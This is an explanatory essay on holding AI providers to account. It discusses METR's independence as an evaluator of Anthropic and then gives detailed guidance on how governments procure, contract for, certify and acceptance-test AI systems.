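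The tokens are probably the weakest part of this argument. METR used most of those it received in the autumn to analyse Anthropic's data, which is more like borrowing equipment than being paid. The funding is a more reasonable worry, but it is indirect, and Gyges admits being unable to prove that anyone meant the money to reach METR. The social ties are harder to dismiss, because people find it difficult to criticise their friends' work harshly, and disclosing the friendship doesn't make it easier.

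METR's later reviews count somewhat against the charge. An evaluator anxious to please wouldn't have written that Anthropic's case was far from adequate, or that the company might have crossed its own warning threshold. But two critical reports don't show what METR would do if a finding put all its access at risk.

METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges thinks only a small fraction of METR's staff evaluate models. How much the small number of evaluators matters depends on the job. Two and a half people were enough to investigate one question for eleven weeks, but six can't watch the whole company for broken commitments and unreported incidents, which is closer to what Amodei described.

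Gyges considers authority the least serious of the three problems, but it matters most for accountability. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor, who works for the government, but Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, and METR's staff know it. Gyges would have preferred a legal agreement that gave a real auditor enforceable powers of oversight, beyond the right to publish.

METR's approach to transparency partly addresses this concern. Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists only have to trust them not to lie and can judge difficult questions for themselves. Competitors could then copy safety practices that work, and scientists who don't stand to profit from faster AI could join the debate about standards. Readers could also identify lenient evaluators by checking whether their conclusions followed from the evidence.

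Cotra also doubts that evaluators should be "verifying" companies' claims at the moment, since claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague to prove or disprove. In Cotra's view, evaluators should instead investigate open questions and produce new evidence. If that is their job, METR's small size and lack of legal powers matter less, but the comparison with bank supervisors no longer fits.

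Transparency is the best way to address concerns about an evaluator's independence, because readers who can see the evidence can judge it themselves, whatever the evaluator's personal ties. Unfortunately, Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in the November assessment, and METR could tell readers only how much was missing, so they still had to rely on METR's judgement.

Transparency also gives METR no authority beyond the threat of bad publicity if a company throws it out or redacts too much. A regulator or legislature could supply that authority. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks Congress should ask for METR's full report. Congress could then read the redacted evidence even if Anthropic objected.

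## Why buyers often cannot verify what they buy

A city that buys AI software usually gets a sales demonstration and some written answers, whereas METR had weeks inside Anthropic to investigate a single question. The city often can't use the system until it has signed a contract, so it becomes accountable to residents for a product it hasn't tested.

Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) studied how this happens in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*. Between December 2023 and June 2024, they interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities, mostly in IT or innovation departments. The cities had acquired AI for purposes ranging from answering residents' questions to detecting gunshots, and five of them could not build such systems themselves. The researchers found the cities through their own contacts and referrals, and most were large, so the interviews can show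 how a purchase goes wrong but can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

### From a need to a signed contract

American cities buy AI under the same rules they use to buy pencils and school buses. For a large purchase, the city describes what it needs, vendors send proposals, a committee scores them, and the winner signs a contract. Suppose the city with the benefits system bought it this way.

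The city can first protect itself when it defines the need. Almost any product will meet a request for "a tool that sorts applications by urgency", but a vendor can fail to meet a requirement that the tool put at most 1% of urgent applications in the slow queue. Adding this limit will probably be harder once vendors have priced their bids without it.

The vendors then answer the city's questions in writing and choose which evidence to include. Johnson and colleagues heard of several vendors that left out basic facts unless the city asked for them. One city bought a chatbot without discussing with the vendor the risk that it would give people false information.

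Next, the committee scores the proposals. A procurement specialist showed the researchers how ten employees had each scored every vendor from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the qualifications of the project team. They then met to pick three vendors for a live demonstration. A well-organised company could do well on both criteria with a system that doesn't work. The demonstration doesn't help much either, because the vendor can choose the examples. Even if the city chose them, it would probably cover far too few urgent claims to show that the system meets the 1% limit.

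The IT department may also review the product, usually to check that the software is secure, easy to use and compatible with the city's other systems. In many of the cities, this was the only review that an AI system had to pass. These criteria suit a payroll program, where reviewers can more or less assume that someone has programmed the right rules. But a machine-learning system derives its rules from data, and it can meet all three criteria while misjudging which families are about to lose their homes. In the standard reviews, staff didn't typically check whether the system worked, or whether its training data resembled the cases it would handle in the city.

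The city then signs the contract, which commits it to a price for a fixed period. If the vendor keeps the product behind a paywall, the city can't use it until then. Some harms appear only in use, so the city agrees on who will pay for them before it knows what they are. Once problems emerged, several employees regretted the terms they had negotiated, but cities often didn't renegotiate. One city that was struggling to reach its vendor discovered that its contract entitled it to five support calls.

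After signing a contract, a city has much less bargaining power. City employees described vendors that refused to hand over data they had collected on residents, or to let the city opt out of new AI features. One city stopped paying for the video-call service Zoom because its staff were uncomfortable with the AI notetaker. Dropping a product was harder when a whole department depended on it, and staff in several cities struggled to switch off AI features that vendors had added to such software.

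### Purchases that skip the review

Even if a city fixed all of these steps, they would not apply to most of its AI. Johnson and colleagues concluded from the interviews that cities usually acquire AI without a formal competition.

| Route | Why it exists | What the city loses |
|---|---|---|
| Buying below a cost threshold | Staff can buy cheap things quickly with a government card | Competing bids, negotiated terms and, in some cities, any central record of the purchase |
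| Using a free or donated tool | No money changes hands, so purchasing rules may not apply | The same |
| Borrowing another government's contract ("piggybacking") | The second government avoids repeating the first one's work | Often, the chance to add its own questions and terms |
| Accepting a new feature in existing software | The vendor updates a product that is already under contract | The whole purchasing process |

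Cost thresholds use price as a measure of risk, so that a city can concentrate on its riskiest projects "based on dollar value", as one procurement director explained. This is sensible for pencils, since a city can't lose much on a small order, but a cheap AI tool can do as much damage as an expensive one. In one city, an employee used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to the vendor, which might then have used it to train its models. Palantir gave New Orleans its predictive policing software for free.

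A city may not even know what AI it has. An IT leader said that departments could buy cheap tools without telling anyone, so the IT staff often found out afterwards. Another employee believed their city had never bought any AI, while colleagues said it had. But one of the seven cities centrally reviews everything that involves an outside company, including donations.

A city that borrows another city's contract can also inherit its omissions. If the first city never asked about error rates, the contract won't cover them, and the second city may assume that somebody else has checked them.

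Most reforms focus on formal bidding. Cities have added questions about AI to their requests for proposals and copied clauses from a model vendor agreement, but neither change affects a tool that an employee buys with a card. Three of the seven cities therefore set up a separate AI review, which staff request through a form or ticket. Some reviewers sort the requests by risk so they can approve a harmless tool within a day and spend their time on the dangerous ones. The review still depends on staff knowing to ask for it, and it worked best where the city could build it into a purchasing system that everyone already had to use.

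The reviewers also need the power to reject a purchase. When a vendor told one IT director that basic facts about its model's performance were "proprietary", the director turned the product down, because city policy made the review compulsory. In other cities the reviewers could object but couldn't stop the purchase, and those cities bought many systems that failed their standards.

Britain has cost thresholds too. According to Good Law Project's *Public bodies hand out AI deals for £500m without competition* (2026), public bodies have signed more than 280 AI contracts without competition since Labour came to power, and the law didn't require a tender for 60% of the contracts in the data. A council, for example, can spend up to £207,720 without a tender. The count is rough because the campaign group relied on a firm that searched contract descriptions for words such as "AI" and "ChatGPT".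 It leaves out a £240 million deal between Palantir and the Ministry of Defence, and the largest contract it includes pays two consultancies to train civil servants in subjects such as AI, leadership and management. Without a competition, the buyer can't compare the vendor's answers with anyone else's or turn to a rival if the vendor refuses to answer, although a competition wouldn't prove that a system works.

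### What vendors write when a buyer asks

Many American governments ask AI vendors the same questions, using a form called the AI FactSheet. The GovAI Coalition, a group of state and local governments, wrote the form to help them find out what they were buying. The coalition now has more than 600 public-sector members. The form has 23 open questions on topics such as a system's purpose, training data and performance. Vendors have to complete it to join the coalition, which keeps a searchable registry of the completed forms.

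In *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues examined all 39 completed forms they could get by October 2025 and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies. Two researchers independently scored the forms from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive disclosure), using a scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group. They settled disagreements by discussion.

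Vendors were best at explaining what their product was for, with 16 of the 39 forms getting the top score. Twenty-two forms got the lowest score on training data. One vendor wrote that it had used "tens of thousands of images" without saying what they showed, and another that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods". Ten forms got the middle score, usually because they named a type of data, such as past permit applications, without saying which towns it came from. For example, a city with many old buildings couldn't tell whether a permit tool had learned from places like it.

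The answers on performance were worse. Twenty-one forms gave no results, although 18 of these mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, that the vendor could have reported. No form got the top score, which required the vendor to explain both how it had tested the system and what it found. None of the vendors had used a public test set, so buyers couldn't compare two products on the same cases.

One of the more forthcoming vendors reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". A buyer can't learn much from this number without knowing how many questions the vendor tested. If the system got nine out of ten right, its true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 61%. If it got 900 out of 1,000 right, the lower limit would be about 88%. Neither figure would be reliable if the test questions were easier than the ones residents ask.

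When asked about performance, some vendors answered a different question. One reported that its product cut the time staff spent writing reports by 70 to 90%. Buyers may want to know this, but a tool could save that much time and still write false reports. Some buyers encourage such answers. A finance specialist in a small city said they didn't care how the AI worked, only "how does it solve the problem?" That is a good question, but the buyer needs test results to answer it.

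These 39 vendors may not be typical. They all chose to join a project about disclosure, so other vendors might reveal even less. But they also knew that competitors might read their answers, so they might tell a single customer more in private. The researchers volunteered in the coalition while they studied it, although this doesn't seem to have made them less critical, since they advised it not to certify products based on the forms alone.

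### Why vendors hold back

The vendors had better reasons for withholding information than the forms suggest. They worried most that competitors would see it. The coalition publishes many of the forms, and American public records laws can force a government to release other documents that vendors send it. One vendor said "everything's FOIAed", referring to the Freedom of Information Act. The risk of disclosure especially worried small companies with little legal help.

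Some of the information buyers ask for is also commercially valuable. Vendors regarded their prompts (the written instructions they give a model), fine-tuning and rules of thumb as their main advantage over other companies. If a product consists mostly of careful instructions to another company's model, publishing those instructions could let competitors copy most of the product.

Disclosure also carries legal risk. A vendor that admits to a high error rate for one group of residents could be helping people sue it, just as a New York employer could by disclosing a poor impact ratio.

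Other vendors can't answer, often because they build their products on a general-purpose model such as GPT-4 and the company that made it doesn't tell them what data it used or how it licensed that data. Several interviewees suggested that the form should let vendors tick a box for the common models, which would at least distinguish vendors who don't know the answer from those who withhold it.

Trade secrecy and ignorance of the underlying model can excuse many of the gaps in what vendors disclose about training data, but very few of the gaps about performance. An error rate reveals little about how a product works, which is what a trade secret protects. A vendor that knows nothing about GPT-4's training data can still run its own finished product on 300 cases and count the mistakes.

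As long as vendors can choose whether to report results, one that publishes an unflattering figure can lose business to one that publishes none. Two of the vendors sold chatbots for office staff. One reported that its chatbot's answers were correct and to the point 79.5% of the time, against a target of 90%. The other claimed "high accuracy based on internal validation tests" and gave no figure. A hurried buyer might well prefer the second product, even though only the first vendor gave a number that anyone could hold it to. A buyer can remove much of the disadvantage of publishing results by rejecting every bid that lacks a figure.

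Kuehnert and colleagues conclude, more mildly, that governments should treat the form as the start of a conversation and follow it with questions, pilots or independent audits. One privacy specialist described a vendor that answered imperfectly but openly because it "felt safe in the relationship" and didn't expect a trap. Such openness may well be the best way to improve a product. Johnson and colleagues report, for instance, that one vendor's openness about the limits of its drones helped a city keep them out of places where they were inaccurate.

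But a friendly conversation makes the vendor accountable only if the city can act on a bad answer, and after signing the contract it often can't. Residents also aren't part of the conversation, so if the vendor admits a weakness in private while the published form still promises "high accuracy", only the city learns about the weakness.

### What has changed in Britain

British councils have had plenty of guidance on buying AI, but much of it was hard to use. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Buying AI* (2024) reviewed 16 laws, policy papers and guides that an English council might consult. These used 14 terms related to fairness, eight related to transparency and more than 50 related to benefit to society. The documents differed on what counts as AI, so a council could struggle to work out which of them applied to its purchase. One suggestion for achieving fairness was to "use only fair and equitable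 datasets", which doesn't tell a buyer how to recognise one. The review found little practical advice on how to question a supplier, for example by requesting the underlying data for testing.

Machirori and Studman (2024) followed this up for the same institute in *Spending wisely*, interviewing 29 people at 19 organisations and holding a workshop with 17 participants. They heard that some councils buy AI because they feel pressure to innovate and save money, and that staff lack the time to examine suppliers' claims. A few large suppliers dominate the market, which limits the alternatives. Some councils had also supplied data to help develop a product without knowing whether they would get the data back or later have to pay for what the supplier learned from it. Machirori and Studman wanted the government to set up a national taskforce for at least three years to write contract templates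 and train council staff to challenge suppliers' claims.

Councils have since gained a more practical guide, the Local Government Association's *Responsibly buying AI*, developed with the equality and data protection regulators. It gives separate lists of questions to the people who plan a purchase, write the tender, judge the bids and manage the contract. It also covers upgrades that add AI to an existing product, and says that deciding not to buy is legitimate. Its questions concern equality and data protection law, so a council could work through all of them and still not know how often the system makes mistakes.

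The Government Digital Service published an AI playbook in February 2025 and a new ethics framework in January 2026, and planned to update the playbook's advice on buying AI in April 2026. In June 2026 the data protection regulator promised guidance on how to vet off-the-shelf AI tools (Lepper, 2026, *Information watchdog to publish guidance for councils on procuring AI*).

The rules have changed less, so although British buyers have better questions to ask than they did in 2024, they have little more power to insist on answers. A new Procurement Act applies to purchases that began on or after 24 February 2025, but Machirori and Studman point out that it has no provisions specific to AI. The Cabinet Office's *PPN 017*, a policy note on AI in procurement, applies to central government, and councils are free to ignore it. The lawyer Tom Whittaker says in *Improving Transparency of AI Use in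 Public Procurement* that the note did not change policy from the 2024 version.

### Four reasons for a missing answer

A buyer can lack the evidence it needs for four reasons, and fixing one may not help with the others. Asking better questions, for example, addresses only one of them.

| Reason | Example | What would help | What wouldn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor will not tell | A vendor calls its error rate proprietary | Rejecting bids without an answer; keeping genuine secrets confidential | A longer questionnaire |
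| The vendor does not know | A vendor can't say what data GPT-4 learned from | Information from the model's developer; tests of the finished product | Pressing the vendor harder |
| The buyer cannot interpret the answer | A city gets a performance score and doesn't know whether it is good | A limit that the buyer sets in advance; expert help; common test sets | More disclosure |
| The buyer never asked | Nobody raises the risk that a chatbot will give false answers | Standard questions; a review of every AI tool, whatever it costs | Penalties for vendors that refuse to answer |

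Buyers' difficulty interpreting vendors' answers may be as common a problem as vendors' secrecy, though it gets less attention. A privacy specialist told Johnson and colleagues that her department asks vendors for figures such as R-squared, which measures how much of the variation in an outcome a model accounts for, but her staff didn't know what value would be acceptable. Existing guidance deliberately leaves each city to decide what is acceptable, because cities differ in how much risk they will tolerate.

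Buyers can judge a vendor's answers more easily if they set a limit in advance. Suppose a vendor truthfully reports 95% overall accuracy and one claim in ten is urgent. The system could be getting every urgent claim right or half of them wrong. A city that has already set a 1% limit on errors in urgent claims will see at once that it needs the error rate for those claims instead.

A buyer can't always tell whether a vendor is hiding information or doesn't have it, since either could leave the box under "training data" empty. The city can find out more by offering to keep the answer confidential, as far as public records law allows, and by asking the vendor to run the system on a few hundred of the city's old claims. If the vendor refuses both, neither the need to keep secrets from competitors nor a lack of information from the maker of its model explains the refusal. The vendor may still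 have an innocent reason, such as the cost of the work, but the refusal is useful for the city to know about before it signs.

An outright refusal is the hardest problem for a single buyer to solve. A small city can threaten to take its business elsewhere, but a large vendor may not miss it, and if every vendor refuses, the city has no alternative. Governments can improve their position by demanding the same answers together, as the GovAI Coalition has tried to do. Even so, several employees in the seven cities resented having to bargain for basic facts, such as what a vendor would do with residents' data. They thought vendors should have to meet such minimum standards before selling to governments.

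## Contract terms, certificates and acceptance tests

Until lawmakers set such standards, a buyer has to get them into its contract. Many government contracts contain few such terms. *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026) sorted 3,771 provisions from 215 AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah, and classed 77% as boilerplate. Only 5.3% concerned transparency, which includes audit rights and duties to report, and 2.4% concerned fairness and accountability. That makes about 200 transparency provisions, so at least a dozen contracts must have had none.

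Michigan's unemployment agency bought a system called MiDAS that wrongly accused more than 34,000 people of fraud between 2013 and 2015. Kim and Kesari say that neither the MiDAS contract nor the contract for its replacement had meaningful provisions for bias testing or independent performance audits. They argue that such provisions could have exposed the problem early, which seems plausible, but only if someone at the agency had used them.

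### Four model texts

A buyer doesn't have to draft these terms from scratch.

| Text | Who has to use it | Most useful part | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI Coalition's vendor agreement | Nobody | A government can attach it to its usual contract | The vendor can refuse to sign it |
| EU model clauses for high-risk AI (2025) | Nobody | They follow the AI Act's requirements | They have to fit into a larger contract, with little advice on how |
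| US memorandum M-25-22 (2025) | Federal agencies | Realistic demonstrations, control of data and protection against lock-in | It instructs agencies, so each one still has to negotiate with the vendor |
| US General Services Administration (GSA) clause (2026) | Vendors that sell large language models under GSA contracts | Tests of the live system and early access to replacement models | Vendors often only have to make "reasonable" or "best" efforts |

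The GovAI Coalition, which also wrote the FactSheet, doesn't let vendors serve on its procurement committee. Its agreement therefore starts from the buyer's position, unlike most standard contracts, which vendors usually write.

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are a working document without official status. A light version covers systems that carry some risk but don't count as high-risk. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, the procurement law scholar Sanchez-Graells calls the 2025 update "really minor" and complains that the commentary doesn't explain how to combine the clauses with the rest of a contract. This is a problem for a small public body, because the clauses leave matters such as acceptance, payment and liability to the main contract. A buyer that copied only the clauses would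 have no right to reject a system that failed its test.

The White House Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), tells federal agencies to seek demonstrations in conditions close to real use, where feasible. Their contracts must also bar vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without explicit consent. The memorandum doesn't cover common commercial products that merely contain some AI, such as a word processor that suggests text.

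GSA, which buys for much of the federal government, closed part of that gap with its own clause. The clause took effect on 19 October and expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It applies only to products based on large language models, so it wouldn't cover every system that sorts benefit claims. Where it applies, it overrides any conflicting vendor terms, including those a user accepts by clicking, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Any buyer should ask for a similar rule, because otherwise the vendor may be able to undo a negotiated right by changing the terms on its website.

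The clause went through three versions and two rounds of comments. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw it, and that a technology trade group still thinks parts of the final text could keep companies out of the government market. A city can copy the wording, but it has less buying power than the federal government, so it should decide which terms it cares about most.

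### Testing, auditing and publishing

An audit right requires the vendor to let the buyer, or a checker the buyer chooses, inspect records and question staff. A test right requires the vendor to let the buyer run its own cases through the system. Vendors often offer a certificate or an existing audit report instead of an audit right, and a demonstration copy of the system instead of a test right.

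A demonstration copy may not behave like the product. The GSA clause lets the government run automated benchmarks on the system as deployed and configured for government users, and requires the vendor to make best efforts to provide the tools. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a blog post on the clause, advises buyers to try running the benchmarks during a pilot. This is good advice, because a buyer that waits for a crisis may discover that the tools don't exist.

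Test rights can also be too vague. The GSA clause lets the government test for any factor it chooses, including "unsolicited ideological content." Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she didn't know exactly what that phrase meant. A vendor can't prepare for such a test, and an official could use it to punish a company for political reasons. The city would do better to attach its criteria and pass mark to the contract, which would also make it harder for the vendor to dispute the result.

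Permission to publish test results is a separate right that buyers easily forget. Some software licences forbid customers to publish results without the vendor's consent. Lawyers call these terms "DeWitt clauses", after a computer scientist whose benchmarks displeased the database company Oracle in the 1980s. Vendors may offer to consider each request, which lets them approve good results and hold back bad ones. The city should secure permission to publish its method, its figures and the version it tested, while agreeing to leave out genuine trade secrets.

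Most contract terms make the vendor answerable only to the buyer. A term requiring published results also lets residents and other cities see how the system performed, so it matters more for accountability than its minor place in a contract suggests.

### Changes, incidents and logs

A vendor can replace the model inside a product after the buyer has tested it. Under the GSA clause, the vendor must use reasonable efforts before replacing a model to give the government access to the old and new models at the same time, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. If the vendor identifies a material change that makes the system less accurate or weakens its safeguards, it must report the change within seven days.

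Many vendors offer only a retirement date. Zava cites Anthropic, which told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet on 30 November and recommended a replacement. Sixty-one days is reasonable notice, but it doesn't help a buyer that has no test cases ready. For the city, the slow part is having caseworkers decide which claims are urgent. If it saves the caseworkers' answers from its first test and doesn't share them with the vendor, it can run the new model on the same claims in an afternoon.

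The seven-day rule has a gap because the seven days start when the vendor identifies a harmful change, so a vendor that doesn't look for one has nothing to report. An update could make the city's system worse at reading handwriting without anyone at the vendor noticing.

Incident clauses have a similar weakness. Vendors usually promise to report security breaches and perhaps service outages, but a system can send urgent claims to the slow queue without either occurring. Even the GSA clause's 72-hour deadline applies to material violations of the clause itself, and a wrong answer may not be one. The city should therefore define an incident by its effect, for example as any fault that could delay urgent claims. It should also ask the vendor to report when the same fault occurs at other customers, since the vendor may learn of it there first.

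To investigate an incident, the city needs logs that record, at a minimum, which version of the system handled a claim, what information the system used, what it recommended and whether a caseworker overruled it. Vendors may offer a dashboard of monthly totals instead, but the city can't use those totals to find out why one family waited six weeks.

For systems that carry out tasks in several steps, the GSA clause requires a summary of the recorded actions, the sources the system retrieved and any access by human reviewers. The clause states that this summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". The summary also covers only what the system records, so a buyer should check a few real records for gaps before signing.

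### Suppliers and exit

The vendor may rent its model from one company and its computers from another. A promise from the vendor is worth little if these suppliers haven't made the same promise to the vendor. Lawyers handle this with "flow-down" clauses, which require the vendor to put certain terms into its contracts with suppliers.

The vendor may be unable to do so. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*, written about the March draft, describes a contractor whose model provider offered only non-negotiable click-through terms. The final clause requires best efforts to vet subcontractors, and its duties apply only to those that handle government data. Nvidia had argued for this limit during the consultation, saying that "obligations should follow the data". The limit makes sense for privacy but works less well for accuracy, because a company can build a faulty model without handling the buyer's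 data.

If an outside company retires the model, the GSA clause requires the vendor to pass on the news within five business days and make best efforts to arrange access to a successor. Zava suggests asking to see the original notice. A buyer could also ask for a list of every outside model and service the product depends on, and for the right to leave the contract if one of them changes.

Exit terms cover what happens when the contract ends. Under the GSA clause, the vendor must permanently delete government data, including copies and any "fine-tuned model weights, embeddings, indexes, and caches" made from it, unless the government directs otherwise in writing. The vendor must document the deletion. Vendors commonly offer to export the customer's files instead, but the export may leave out the history of recommendations and corrections that a replacement system would need.

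Deletion can also destroy evidence. A claimant might appeal a year after the city has left the vendor, and the city would then need to show how the system handled the claim. The city should collect readable logs before it asks the vendor to delete anything.

Someone also has to pay for the move. If the government ends a contract for cause, the GSA clause caps what the vendor owes towards decommissioning costs at 25% of the affected order, or $250,000 on a $1 million order. In the national dataset that Kim and Kesari used, the average state AI contract lasted seven years, so a bad exit clause can bind a state for a long time. They recommend shorter contracts on the principle of "no test, no renewal".

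### What EU law makes companies tell each other

Once the EU AI Act's high-risk rules start, customers will get some of this information without having to negotiate for it. Vendors of high-risk systems must give customers instructions that state the system's purpose, its expected accuracy and the measure used, and any known circumstances that could worsen its performance. Where appropriate, the instructions must also state how well the system performs for particular groups of people. They must explain how staff can oversee the system and collect its logs.

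The Act also requires a business that supplies a component for a high-risk system to agree in writing to give the vendor the information and technical access it needs to comply, although many free and open-source tools are exempt. Makers of general-purpose models already have to give companies that build on them documentation that includes the type and origin of the training data. This should make it harder for a vendor to claim ignorance of the model inside its product. Some open-source models are exempt and older models have more time to comply. The Act protects trade secrets in both cases.

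A buyer must also monitor a high-risk system and tell the vendor about serious incidents immediately, because the vendor may be the only one who can fix the fault for everybody. A buyer that substantially modifies the system, or gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk, takes on the vendor's legal duties.

These rules don't set a minimum accuracy, so the buyer has to judge whether the stated accuracy is good enough and whether it will hold for local cases. A contract can set the minimum accuracy the system must reach.

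### How to read a certificate

If the city asks for audit rights, the vendor might instead send an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a SOC 2 report. Both can be useful, but neither is likely to show how often the system misplaces an urgent claim.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how an organisation manages AI, for example how it assesses risks and assigns responsibilities, but it doesn't certify a product. The scope statement lists the activities the certifier examined, often with the sites or products concerned, and a company can leave whole departments out of the scope. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a check at least once a year. Because the certifier can suspend it between checks, the city should confirm its status with the certifier rather than rely on a copy from the vendor's website.

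The city should also ask for the "statement of applicability", which lists the controls the vendor has adopted and its reasons for excluding others. Under the standard, a vendor should manage risks from its suppliers, but its certification doesn't extend to those suppliers.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds AI-specific requirements to a general standard for certifiers, including what auditors must know about AI and how much time an audit needs. The general standard bars certifiers from consulting on the management systems they certify. An accreditation body such as UKAS can check that a certifier follows these rules. An unaccredited firm may still certify honestly, but the city has no independent reason to think it does.

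SOC 2, which comes from the American accountancy profession, is an accountant's report on a company's controls, so strictly speaking nobody is "SOC 2 certified". A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often three months to a year, and includes the accountant's tests and their results. Every report covers security, and the company chooses whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy or "processing integrity", which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately. Checks of processing integrity don't normally measure whether a model's judgements are right.

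The most important omissions often concern other companies' controls. Under the "carve-out" method, the report names a supplier but excludes its controls, so the buyer needs separate evidence about them. Under the "inclusive" method, the accountant also examines the supplier's relevant controls. The report may also list controls that customers have to operate themselves, and the vendor's controls may not be enough without them.

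The table shows how the city might read the two documents, using invented details.

| Document and item | What it contains | What the city should conclude |
|---|---|---|
| ISO certificate: scope | Development of document-search software at the head office | The certificate doesn't cover the benefits system, which another office built |
| ISO certificate: dates | March 2024 to March 2027 | The certifier issued it before ISO/IEC 42006 existed, and it will expire during the contract |
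| ISO certificate: certifier | No accreditation mark | The city should ask who, if anyone, has checked the certifier |
| SOC 2: type and period | Type 2, January to June 2026 | The report contains no evidence about the new model that the vendor installed in August |
| SOC 2: categories | Security and availability | The accountant gave no opinion on privacy |
| SOC 2: suppliers | Cloud host and model provider carved out | The city needs evidence from both companies |
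| SOC 2: customer controls | Customers must close the accounts of departing staff | The city has to assign this job to someone |
| SOC 2: test results | 3 of 25 sampled software changes lacked approval | The true share could plausibly be as high as 28%; the city should ask whether any were model updates |

The last row is easy to miss because an accountant can give a clean overall opinion and still record exceptions in the detailed results. Vendors sometimes cover the months since the report with a "bridge letter", their own statement that nothing important has changed. The city should treat this letter as a first-party claim.

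Vendors normally share SOC 2 reports only with customers and serious prospects who agree to keep them confidential. The city can use the report to improve its own controls, but can't show it to residents who ask why the city trusted the vendor.

### Running an acceptance test

An acceptance test shows whether the product works well enough for the buyer to accept and pay for it. *Procuring Trust*, by Markham (2026) of the law firm Gowling WLG, recommends that the buyer begin with a single page stating what the tool is for and what level of error is acceptable. The vendor supplies its own test evidence, and the buyer then checks it under conditions that reflect real use.

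Suppose the vendor says its system sorts 95% of claims correctly. The city draws 400 recent claims at random and has caseworkers decide the right answers in advance. It then runs the claims through the version it intends to buy, without letting the vendor see the answers. The system gets 364 right, which is 91%.

Some of the shortfall could be bad luck, so the city works out a 95% interval for the true accuracy:

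0.91 ± 1.96 × √(0.91 × 0.09 / 400) = 0.91 ± 0.028

The interval runs from about 88% to 94%, so the vendor's figure of 95% does not hold for this city. A system with a true accuracy of 95% would make 20 mistakes on average in 400 claims, and would make 36 or more in fewer than one test in a thousand.

The contract should say beforehand what each result will mean. With a 5% risk of error in each direction, the rule for 400 claims would look like this:

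| Correct answers | Meaning | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 388 or more | Good evidence that local accuracy is at least 95% | The city accepts the system |
| 373 to 387 | The test can't settle the matter | The vendor pays for a larger test, or the two sides agree a lower price |
| 372 or fewer | Good evidence that local accuracy is below 95% | The city can reject the system or give the vendor one chance to fix it |

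Vendors will reasonably object to the first row, because a system that is right exactly 95% of the time would score 388 or more in only about 4% of tests. The city could compromise by setting the pass mark at 93% or using a larger sample.

The vendor may have been telling the truth about its own test. Suppose the system got 304 of the city's 320 typed claims right (95%), but only 60 of the 80 handwritten ones (75%). If the vendor tested only typed claims, both its figures and the city's are correct. This breakdown is the most useful result for improving the system, because it shows what to fix. Any second test needs new claims, or the vendor could tune the system to the ones it has already seen.

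A system that falls short of its claimed accuracy may still be worth buying. If the city's own caseworkers are right only 88% of the time, a system that is right 91% of the time might be worth having at a lower price. To compare them fairly, the city would have to test the caseworkers on the same claims.

Even a pass would not have shown that the system meets the limit the city cares about most, which is that no more than 1% of urgent claims end up in the slow queue. If one claim in ten is urgent, a random sample of 400 contains only about 40 urgent ones. Even if the system got all 40 right, it could still be misplacing up to 7% of all urgent claims. The acceptance test therefore needs a second part that uses the larger sample of urgent claims described earlier, and the system should have to pass both parts.

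### Buyers without leverage

A large vendor may refuse all of this to a town of 20,000 people, but the town can buy jointly with other governments. In the dataset that Kim and Kesari used, more than four in five state AI contracts went through NASPO ValuePoint, a programme in which one state negotiates a contract that other states and local governments can adopt. This gives buyers more bargaining power for less work, but they inherit any gaps in the first contract. Smaller members should therefore raise their demands before the lead state negotiates.

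Towns can also pool their test cases. Ten towns that each contributed 30 urgent claims would have 300, just enough to support the 1% limit if the system made no mistakes. The result would apply to the group as a whole, so a town with unusually many handwritten claims should still check some of its own claims.

The town could also pay for a pilot lasting a few months. The system would recommend a queue for each claim while caseworkers kept sorting claims as before, so no family would depend on an untested product. Paying a modest fee gives the town a contract that can set out its test rights, its permission to publish and an end date. A free pilot can bypass the town's purchasing rules, and staff may come to rely on the system before anyone has decided to buy it.

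The town could also limit how it uses the system. Given the results above, it might use it only for typed claims. Or it might let the system move claims to the front of the line but never to the back, with a caseworker still reading every claim within a few days. An urgent claim that the system missed would then wait a few days instead of six weeks. This saves less staff time, but that is reasonable when the town can't measure the system's mistakes well.

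If the vendor won't allow a test and the town can't limit the damage from mistakes, the town should not buy the system. Claims will still be delayed because caseworkers are busy, and those delays do harm too, but the town at least knows how its current process works and can change it without asking a vendor.

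## Checking a vendor's system once it is in use

Suppose the city buys the benefits system after all and caseworkers start using it. The city still can't see inside the system, but it now has a record of what the system recommended for each claim and what the caseworkers later decided. With this record and black-box access, the city can measure how accurate the system is on local claims and notice when its behaviour changes, though it will learn much less about the reasons for either.

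### Testing the system on local cases

The best-known case of buyers checking a vendor's accuracy figures involves a model for predicting sepsis, released in 2018 by Epic Systems, the leading US vendor of electronic health records. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model. Because it was proprietary, a hospital could either trust Epic's figures or run its own test, called local validation.

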